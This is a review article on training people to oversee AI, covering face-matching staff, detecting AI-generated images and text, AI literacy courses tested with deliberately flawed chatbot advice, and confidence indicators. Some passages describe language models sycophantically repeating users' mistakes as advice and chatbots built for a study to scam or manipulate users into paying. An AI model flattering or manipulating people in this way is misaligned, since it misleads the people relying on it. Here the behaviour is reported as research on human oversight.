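The Australian review staff each checked about 60 candidate lists a day, or more than 10,000 a year. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Even if every fraudulent application produced a list with a matching photo, an officer would see one only about every seven working days, and would probably never learn of a match they missed.

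In these conditions, practice doesn't seem to produce skill. Length of service didn't predict accuracy in either passport study. Both studies compared different people at one point in time, so some individuals may have improved, or the best may have moved to other jobs. But staff who had done the work for years were no more accurate than students who had never done it.

Passport staff may be even less accurate at work, where matches are probably rarer than in the test. Half of the test lists contained a match, and in laboratory studies of identity checks, people miss more impostors when impostors are rare. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the daily lists, which would at least let the passport office measure how many its staff miss.

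## Training people to recognise AI-generated images and text

Researchers who ask people to pick out AI-generated images or text know where each item came from, so they can score every answer, which passport offices cannot do. Their experiments test whether people can tell where something came from, not whether it is correct, since both chatbots and people can write true or false sentences. They still directly test training people on AI output, and they measure how often trainees reject something genuine.

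Here a hit is an AI-generated item that someone identifies, and a false alarm is a genuine item that they call AI-generated.

### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) had 32 US government analysts judge 40 images, take a 30-minute lesson and judge 40 more. The lesson covered five kinds of flaw, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and physically impossible shadows. It used 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, some with compression marks or poor focus, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated.

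Before the lesson, the analysts were right 72% of the time. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger set of images that the test drew from, so professional experience gave no visible advantage.

Kamali and colleagues split the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. This design, called counterbalancing, lets researchers compare scores on the same images with and without the lesson, so they don't mistake an easier second set for an improvement.

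They report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, with a gain of 14 points on real images and 4 on AI-generated ones. These figures are doubtful. They measure how much more one group improved than the other, but both groups took the lesson, so its effect cancels out. What remains is mostly the difference in difficulty between the two sets, because one group moved on to easier images and the other to harder ones. The paper's regression results also allow the more useful comparison, of each set with itself:

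| Images | Set A, before and after | Set B, before and after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | 5.5 points |
| AI-generated | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | 8 points |
| Real | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | 3 points |

On this reading, the lesson added five or six points, mostly on AI-generated images. The paper's signal detection analysis fits this smaller figure, because analysts became slightly more inclined to call an image AI-generated, whereas a gain mainly on real images would have made them less inclined to. They still got clearly better at telling AI-generated images from real ones (d′ rose by 0.36), and nothing suggests that they got worse at recognising real photographs.

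Every analyst took the lesson after judging 40 images, so the experiment can't show whether any improvement came from the teaching or the practice. It also didn't include a later test of whether any improvement lasted.

### When suspicion passes for skill

Other courses have made people doubt genuine images. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (2025), Chen, Seo and colleagues trained 237 Americans to spot faces made by StyleGAN, a family of image generators. Some learned about typical flaws, some saw real faces next to the synthetic faces supposedly made from them, and some did both. After one session, people caught 71% of the synthetic faces, up from 52%, but they also called 41% of real faces synthetic, up from 36%.

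The last row of the table shows how people could have reached the same hit rate with no new skill, even though the first figure alone would make the training look excellent. The d′ values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| | Synthetic faces caught | Real faces called synthetic | d′ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 36% | 0.41 | 58% |
| After one session | 71% | 41% | 0.79 | 65% |
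| Hypothetical: more suspicion, same skill | 71% | 56% | 0.41 | 58% |

The trainees did much better than the hypothetical group, so they had learned something. But they had also become more inclined to flag faces as synthetic, and whether that helps depends on how common synthetic faces are. Half of the faces in the test were synthetic. If only 50 of 1,000 were, and people flagged at the same rates, they would classify 634 correctly before training and 598 after it. After training, they would catch about 10 more synthetic faces but wrongly flag about 46 more real ones. At these rates, the training improves overall accuracy only if at least a fifth of the faces are synthetic.

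A second session made the results slightly worse. The hit rate stayed at about 70%, but false alarms rose to 43%, mainly among people who had studied only flaws. Chen and colleagues think this happened because that group's lessons contained no real faces, so they never learned how much oddness is normal. A course for overseers could avoid this problem by including plenty of good outputs.

*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* describes a smaller trial that found the same trade-off. The trial randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or a control group. The trained group scored only 2.8 points higher than the control group, because its members had become better at spotting synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones.

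Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested people on single faces and also showed some participants a real face beside a synthetic one and asked which was synthetic. Participants couldn't score higher on the paired test just by being more suspicious of faces in general. The training took five minutes, and the trained and untrained groups were different people.

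| Participants | Synthetic faces caught, untrained and trained | Right choice of two, untrained and trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers | 31% → 51% | 42% → 48% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 54% → 64% |

Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than guessing because synthetic faces looked more real to them than real ones did. Training removed that illusion but didn't give them a usable skill. The share of synthetic faces they identified rose by 20 percentage points, but they called real faces synthetic about as often, so they were still no better than chance at telling the two apart. Super-recognisers did gain a usable skill. Their average scores imply that they called roughly 37% of real faces synthetic with or without training, so they didn't identify more synthetic faces just by calling more faces synthetic.

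### Tips, games and feedback

Most of these studies tested one or two lessons, using faces. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons, using many kinds of images, including some that had gone viral. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of the lessons or to no lesson, and tested them again two weeks later on new images.

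| Lesson | AI images identified | Real images accepted | AI images identified two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% |
| Written tips on five kinds of flaw | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| The same tips with example images | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| A game of finding the flaw | 66% | 81% | 62% |
| Ten images with feedback | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| An explanation of how image generators work | 64% | 84% | 64% |

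Only the two sets of tips clearly helped, and the set with examples helped more. After two weeks, no group did significantly better than the people who had no lesson. The groups who had read tips were still about five points ahead, but only 764 people took the second test, too few to tell a gap of that size from chance. Some of the benefit may have lasted, though most of the benefit from the tips with examples had gone.

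Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their data don't establish this. People who saw the tips with examples accepted four points fewer real images than the untrained group, with a plausible range from one point more to nine points fewer.

The untrained group did no better on the second test than on the first, so practice without feedback seems to help little in this kind of task, unlike in the screening problems, where it added 24 points. Practice is therefore less likely to explain the analysts' improvement.

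Feedback on ten images didn't help either, and more feedback may not be enough. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nightingale and Farid in which people got feedback after judging each of 128 faces but didn't improve as they went along.

A longer course that combined feedback with guidance on what to notice worked far better. In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues describe an hour of training based on their finding that synthetic faces are too average. These faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People often read these signs backwards and assume that an odd-looking face is the fake.

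Dawel and colleagues had 45 people rate about 100 faces on those six qualities. They told participants which faces were synthetic, but not how the qualities differed between real and synthetic faces. Before and after this training, participants had to pick the one synthetic face out of three, where guessing would give 33% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, and everyone improved. Because every trio had exactly one synthetic face, participants couldn't have improved just by calling more faces synthetic. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada got equally strong results with new participants. This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but nobody yet knows how long it lasts.

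### Telling AI text from human writing

Early attempts to train people on text were discouraging. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked online workers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. Untrained people were right 58% of the time when the machine was OpenAI's GPT-2, but did no better than guessing, at 50%, when it was the successor model, GPT-3.

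Clark and colleagues then tested three brief lessons on new groups who judged GPT-3's writing. Accuracy was 52% after a list of features to look for, 55% after three practice passages with explanations, and 53% after three pairs of human and machine passages. Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference overall, and their effect wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Although the practice passages improved accuracy only slightly, people who had seen them guessed "machine" 44% of the time, up from 35%, and their reasons referred to the content of a passage about twice as often.

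Feedback worked better in a more recent experiment. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of passages of about 100 words and tried to tell which was which. Both passages continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. People who learned after each pair whether they were right averaged 65% correct, compared with 55% for those who didn't. Only the feedback group improved over the 17 pairs. Each pair contained one passage of each kind, so becoming more suspicious of every text can't explain this gain either.

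Much of the benefit seems to have come from correcting false beliefs. Without feedback, people relied heavily on the assumption that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and some applied a mistaken theory so consistently that they scored well below chance. The most confident answers were wrong more than half the time without feedback, but usually right with it. A teacher who suspects a student of handing in a chatbot's essay may likewise be certain of an untested theory.

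Using language models often may not teach people what a course would. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how accurate they were, with or without feedback. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which reasoning ability predicted success but time spent on smartphones and social media didn't. Neither measure singles out people who write or edit with these systems every day, and they may well do better. But casual exposure provides little feedback, because a reader who mistakes a chatbot's post for a person's usually never finds out.

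### Why the cues go out of date

Teaching people to spot AI-generated images by their malformed hands works only while image generators draw hands badly. Once the generators improve, this training may even do harm, because people may take normal hands as a sign that an image is real.

Such clues disappear because of how StyleGAN is trained. It has two networks, one that generates faces and one that classifies images as generated or photographed. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer distinguish the two kinds of image, so it tends to remove any visible flaw that helps the second network.

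People have become less accurate at recognising AI output as generators have improved. Their accuracy fell from 58% with GPT-2 to 50% with GPT-3. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a systematic review, reports that people were better at telling real faces from the output of older generators than from that of StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports the finding in its title for pictures made with ChatGPT.

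Research on training also takes time to appear. Kamali and colleagues taught their analysts in 2024, with images from that year's generators, and their paper dates from June 2026. It shows that a half-hour lesson can work, but an organisation teaching the same lesson now would need new examples and would have to check that the five kinds of flaw still occur.

Training on faces from one generator can help people spot faces from another. Chen and colleagues trained people on StyleGAN3 faces but also tested them on faces from the older StyleGAN2, chosen to have no obvious flaws. People caught about 36% of these before training and 59% after one session, a bigger rise than on the StyleGAN3 faces (68% to 84%). Added suspicion accounts for some of that rise, but probably not most of it, because false alarms rose by only five points.

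None of these studies set out to test the more important direction, from the generators people were taught about to newer ones. Dawel says in UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that the next step is to test whether the training works on other AI-generated faces. Overall impressions might remain useful after specific flaws, such as a third front tooth, disappear. But Gray and colleagues note that the averageness of synthetic faces is thought to come from the way StyleGAN and similar systems produce them, so faces from generators that work differently may not share it.

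## AI literacy courses tested with wrong AI advice

AI literacy courses teach people how AI works in general, in the hope that this will help them judge any particular answer. They are meant to stay useful longer than lessons about the flaws in AI-generated images, which need constant updating. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the plan for an experiment on bad AI advice, uses a common definition of AI literacy as the skills people need to evaluate AI critically, work well with it and use it as a tool.

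Most of these courses now focus on language models, the systems behind chatbots. They explain that a model produces text by predicting what comes next, which is why its text can be fluent but wrong. They also teach how to write a good prompt (the request given to the model) and check the reply.

### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

Many studies measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people rated themselves on eight statements, such as being able to use AI skilfully in their daily work. They gave themselves an average of 5.2 out of 7 on seven of the statements. The eighth was worded the other way round, as *never* being alert to privacy and security problems. Fifteen people agreed with it, though many of them had probably misread it.

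More fundamentally, people can't count the errors they failed to notice. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) asked 116 French pupils how well they knew ChatGPT and what they thought of it. The pupils' answers were practically uncorrelated (0.01) with their scores on science problems they solved with a chatbot's help. The questionnaire wasn't validated for their age group, but a school couldn't have used it to tell which of these pupils used the chatbot well.

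### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A better test is to give trained people wrong advice and see what they do. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did this in summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which a random half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered advice, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be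 able to identify them. Participants did not have to consult the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

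These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice in the flawed set was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

Wrong AI advice still misled doctors who had 20 hours of training. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more.

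An earlier trial of trained doctors has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained doctors who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for trained doctors who had only conventional resources. The paper presents this as support for AI education, but the comparison measures the value of the model, not of the course. The model working alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. They may have prompted it badly, or they may have rejected or left out some of its good advice, which is also a failure of oversight.

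The trial with planted errors may also have measured the effect of wrong information from any source, not just AI, since no group saw the same errors in, say, a colleague's notes. The risk to patients is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. A course about AI might help if doctors trust AI too much, but if they accept plausible advice from anyone, they need practice in checking a diagnosis against the evidence.

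### Four minutes of reading

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The training text, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, showed its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it. The study had the comparison group that the doctors' trials lacked, and the researchers measured what pupils did with both right and wrong advice.

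The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles. They saw ChatGPT's solution to each puzzle and decided whether to use it. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong. The d′ values below are approximate because they come from group averages.

| | Training text (19 pupils) | Control text (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 51% | 44% |
| Right answers rejected | 37% | 19% |
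| Discrimination (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. The training made pupils reject more of ChatGPT's right answers, without clearly helping them catch the wrong ones. The sample is too small to establish that pupils got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but nothing suggests that they improved. Puppart and Aru left out five pupils who had skimmed the training text in under 30 seconds, which, if anything, should have made the training look better. The trained pupils still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

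Pupils who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT still needed to be able to solve the puzzle, and they usually chose another wrong answer. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then picked from four other options, one of which was correct. They picked the correct one 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse as they went along. Urging people to be sceptical again failed to improve their performance, and tended to make it worse.

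Other short lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* describes an experiment in which people who read about AI delegated 14 percentage points more of their decisions to it, and did better because its advice was mostly good. A lesson can therefore make people rely on AI more or less, depending partly on its content. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), AI literacy lessons had worked only for people with certain characteristics.

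### A workshop on questioning the chatbot

Clerc and colleagues tested a longer lesson with more practice. In a two-hour workshop, pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail. They discussed faulty replies together. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether each of several prompts would get a good answer, tried it and revised it if necessary.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils were not told that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

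| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was that pupils who had attended the workshop were about twice as likely to ask follow-up questions after a poor prompt. Their judgments of whether a reply was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good. Untrained pupils' answers tended to get worse when they replaced a good prompt with one of their own, but trained pupils' answers did not.

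It is less clear that the pupils had become better at telling good prompts from poor ones, because the difference in d′ (0.53 against 0.28) could easily be due to chance. The gain in final scores was small, and the pupils had a chatbot available throughout, so the scores don't measure how much science they learned.

The workshop's exercises came from other subjects, so its effects carried over to new material, at least for two days. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and nobody tested the pupils' science knowledge beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed in ability or motivation from the start.

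### When the AI repeats the user's mistake

Language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). If an overseer tells a chatbot a mistaken opinion, it may repeat the mistake as advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to train people to prevent this.

The 60 participants, who were 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. They ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice after, with a new situation each time. In training, everyone watched a short video about AI literacy and sycophancy. One group then learned five general prompting tips, while the other learned five strategies against sycophancy, including leaving their own assumptions out of the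 prompt and asking the model for criticism and evidence.

For each extra wrong item in a person's first ranking, the model's advice contained about 0.25 more wrong items on average. People whose errors reappeared in the advice had worse final rankings.

After the special training, the model was much less likely to put a person's wrong item in the same position (the odds fell by about 74% relative to the group given general tips). But it repeated wrong items overall about as often as before. People's final rankings didn't improve significantly in either group, so the introductory video had no visible effect on their decisions.

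Even the partial success is uncertain. On one measure, the specially trained group started with more closely matching rankings, so some of the later drop may be a return to normal. Koyuturk and colleagues call their results preliminary and tested people only in the same session. An overseer could still avoid part of the problem by privately writing down a verdict before asking for the model's.

### Playing the part of a language model

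*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, a 15-minute exercise that teaches people about language models by having them act as one. Players go through the main stages of a chatbot's training by predicting the next word in a text, imitating example answers and choosing the reply that a reward system would prefer. The exercise also covers how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

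Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a real charity, tried to get money for no good reason, or recommended hotels and promoted some as "featured". No real money changed hands.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after LLMimic. In the history group, 32% of people paid the scammer. For someone with that chance of giving in, the reduction would lower it to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, and the reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

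Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise seems to make people more resistant in general, to legitimate requests as well as manipulation. They found some hints of discernment: among people who paid, those who were trained gave more to the charity and less to the scammer than those who weren't. But these comparisons leave out everyone who refused, and the training affected who refused.

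The players also rated their own AI literacy higher than the other group did, at 55 versus 51 out of 70. These ratings didn't explain the effect, because people who rated themselves higher were no harder to persuade. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the exercise, so how long the resistance lasts is unknown.

### General knowledge and particular answers

These trials suggest that general knowledge about AI can change how readily people accept an answer and how much they question it, but there is little evidence that it helps them identify which answers are wrong. This is roughly what one would expect from the courses' content. Learning that language models sometimes invent facts tells people something about how common errors are, but it doesn't help them recognize a false sentence.

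Medical students showed the same difficulty after a lecture on what AI can and can't do. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by it more than the remaining students reported, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but not whether their answers had improved. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so the lecture may still have helped somewhat.

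Knowledge of the subject seems more useful for spotting a wrong answer. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming made better use of an AI's programming advice (a correlation of 0.37), as did those who enjoyed thinking hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than their seniors. Both findings compare different people, so they don't prove that teaching someone the subject would have the same effect.

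Expertise doesn't fully protect people from wrong AI advice either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

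### Traffic lights for each answer

If overseers don't know enough to find an error themselves, an organisation can give them information about each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had taken AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage rating and a coloured light for each piece of advice.

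The rating was the average confidence of three language models. According to the registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

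Doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This gain is about half the size of the drop that the planted errors caused in the first trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Every doctor was trained, so we don't know whether untrained doctors would have gained as much from the ratings. The doctors also saw the general accuracy figure and the individual ratings together, so we can't tell from the overall gain which of them helped.

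Extra information doesn't always work so well. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task unaided, had information showing that the system had very low confidence, and had the expertise to understand it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting AI advice and found that richer displays changed how often people followed it but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. The lights may have worked better because they singled out particular answers and were hard to overlook.

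### When the ratings are wrong

The ratings came from language models, which can also make mistakes, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. Their task may also have been unusually easy, because the researchers wrote the errors into the advice, where they may have stood out. When ChatGPT makes an error by itself, other models trained on similar material may also rate it as plausible. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80% and the three ratings were 95%, 95% and 60%, the average would be 83% and the light would be orange, despite one model's much lower rating.

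A missed error could do more harm with a light than without one, because a doctor may relax when the light isn't red. Suppose that doctors with no lights catch half of an AI's errors. With lights, they catch 75% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the raters:

| Share of errors marked red | Errors caught out of 50, with lights | Errors caught out of 50, without lights |
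|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 25 |
| 55% | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 18 | 25 |

On these assumptions, the lights help only if they mark more than about 55% of the errors. False alarms also matter. Half of the cases in the trial contained errors, so a red light had a good chance of marking a real error. If only 5% of the advice were wrong, most red lights could be false alarms, as in the example of the 1,000 answers. Doctors might then start to ignore the lights, or overturn good advice because of them.

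A hospital could measure how often the lights are right by running them on past cases where the diagnosis is known and the AI's errors are its own rather than planted. It could also include some misleading lights in a trial to test whether doctors still catch a serious error when the light is green.

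## Teaching people where a particular AI system fails, and keeping them alert

Besides marking individual answers as doubtful with a coloured light, an organisation can teach overseers in advance which kinds of case its AI system gets wrong. They don't need a general education in AI to use this knowledge. A claims handler who knows that a system misreads handwritten invoices can check those closely and accept most of the rest. But someone has to identify the system's failures first, and the overseer has to be paying attention when one occurs, perhaps months after the training.

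### Finding the weak spots

People aren't very good at working out an AI's weak spots from examples. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants had to describe the weak spots in their own words. Only half did so accurately, and those who did made significantly better decisions afterwards. The team therefore built a program to find and describe the weak spots, and used its output to train people. Their main test involved spotting traffic lights in blurred photos taken from cars.

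The method has four steps:

- **Record people's habits.** 25 people judged photos alone and then with an AI's answer on the screen. For each photo, the researchers had the right answer, a person's unaided answer, the AI's answer and a record of whether people used it.
- **Find regions where the habits are mistaken.** The program places similar photos close together and searches for clusters in which people would do better by following one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI".
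- **Describe each region in words.** A language model reads captions of 15 photos from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description. The program then picks an outside photo that fits the description and an inside photo that doesn't, and the model tries again.
- **Teach the regions one at a time,** with practice and feedback.

The program scores a region by how many mistakes its rule would prevent:

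**gain = mistakes people make by habit − mistakes they would make by following the rule**

If people would make 30 mistakes on 100 photos by following their habits, and 18 by always using the AI's answer, the gain is 12. The region also can't be tiny or huge, and its rule has to be the right one for most of its photos.

One region consisted of empty highways at night. The model first described the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not the lack of cars, because captions rarely mention what is absent. After comparing the region with a busy city street at night, the model added that the highway was not congested.

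Before the lessons, participants read a card giving the AI's accuracy, which was 78% overall and 90% on photos with more than five traffic lights, but only 62% on photos with one to four. In each lesson, they judged a photo, using the AI's answer if they wished, and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the description of the region, the rule, how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and a gallery of similar photos. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

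The researchers ran a second test with multiple-choice exam questions and advice from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. The table gives the share of right answers in both tests.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
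| The same, with the rule also shown beside each answer | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, only the rule beside each answer | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice and feedback, without the descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |

In the traffic light test, the lessons added 5.4 points. The trained people working with the AI did better than either the AI or people alone, which teams of people and AI usually fail to do. The untrained group had also read the card, so the 5.4 points were in addition to any benefit from the card.

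It is less clear whether the descriptions caused the improvement. Mozannar and colleagues point out that practice and feedback without them brought no significant improvement. But that version reached 80.4%, and the difference between it and the full lessons could be due to chance. An organisation that can't build such a program might get part of the benefit from a well-chosen set of practice cases.

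The lessons did not help people with the exam questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often revealed its uncertainty, so people already knew when to doubt it. The wide gap in ability probably mattered too. Knowing that an AI is weak on a subject is only useful if you can do better yourself, and these people got barely half of the questions right without help.

### A debugging exercise that lowered trust

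Teaching people about a system's failures can also make them underrate it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI judged each review and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people were right less often even with its help, so most of them would have done better by following it more.

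Three-quarters of the participants did a debugging exercise between two rounds of ten reviews. They went through eight reviews, corrected highlights that seemed misleading, said whether the AI's verdict was right, and then saw the answers. He et al. hoped this would teach people when to distrust the AI and its highlights.

| | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 67% | 63% |
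| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People used good advice less and got no better at resisting bad advice. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but the changes in reliance on the AI were not clearly larger than in the group that skipped the exercise. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

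Another possible explanation is the design of the exercise. The AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews, but on only 20% elsewhere. He and colleagues chose the higher share to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how accurate the AI was. However, anyone who took the practice reviews as typical would have concluded that the AI was right only about half the time. The share of people who switched to the AI's right answers fell the most among those who saw its failures first, from 43% to 29%. A course that uses many errors for practice should therefore tell people how common errors are in real work.

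*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) found a more encouraging result from teaching people about a model's performance. An interactive tutorial on the particular model in use led people who were good at the task to rely on the model less where they could outperform it. The tutorial made no difference to people who were bad at the task, so, as with the exam questions, the lesson helped only those who had a better alternative to relying on the AI.

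### Practice when nobody knows the right answer

These methods all need cases with known answers. Staff who screen reports of child maltreatment don't have such cases, because nobody can say for certain what would have happened to a child if the decision had been different. An AI risk score also predicts a specific outcome, such as whether a court will later remove the child from home, which is narrower than what the staff care about.

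In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose a different aim for training, which is to teach overseers to compare the AI's prediction with what they know that isn't in the model's input. In child welfare, that includes the written account of the case. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised on a series of past cases. With practice, their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, and their explanations drew on the written accounts.

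Resembling experienced workers is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the novices are right. They may have learned any blind spots the experienced workers share.

Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more when it agreed with them more often on questions they felt sure about. This is sensible if they are right on those questions, but if they and the model make the same confident mistakes, each mistake makes the model look more trustworthy.

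Lessons about factual errors may also cover only a small part of what overseers need to catch. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded their work with AI. Of the 172 times students stepped in, 74% involved an output that didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or too complex, and only 17% involved an error. The true share of errors was probably higher, because the journals can't include errors that the students missed.

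### Letting operators experience a failure

Overseers who know where a system fails still need to keep checking its outputs. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures keeps people checking. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid make occasional wrong diagnoses. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant data participants looked up before acting on a diagnosis.

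People who had experienced the aid's failures checked more thoroughly, though still not completely. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least. So the training reduced the risk of missing an error but didn't remove it.

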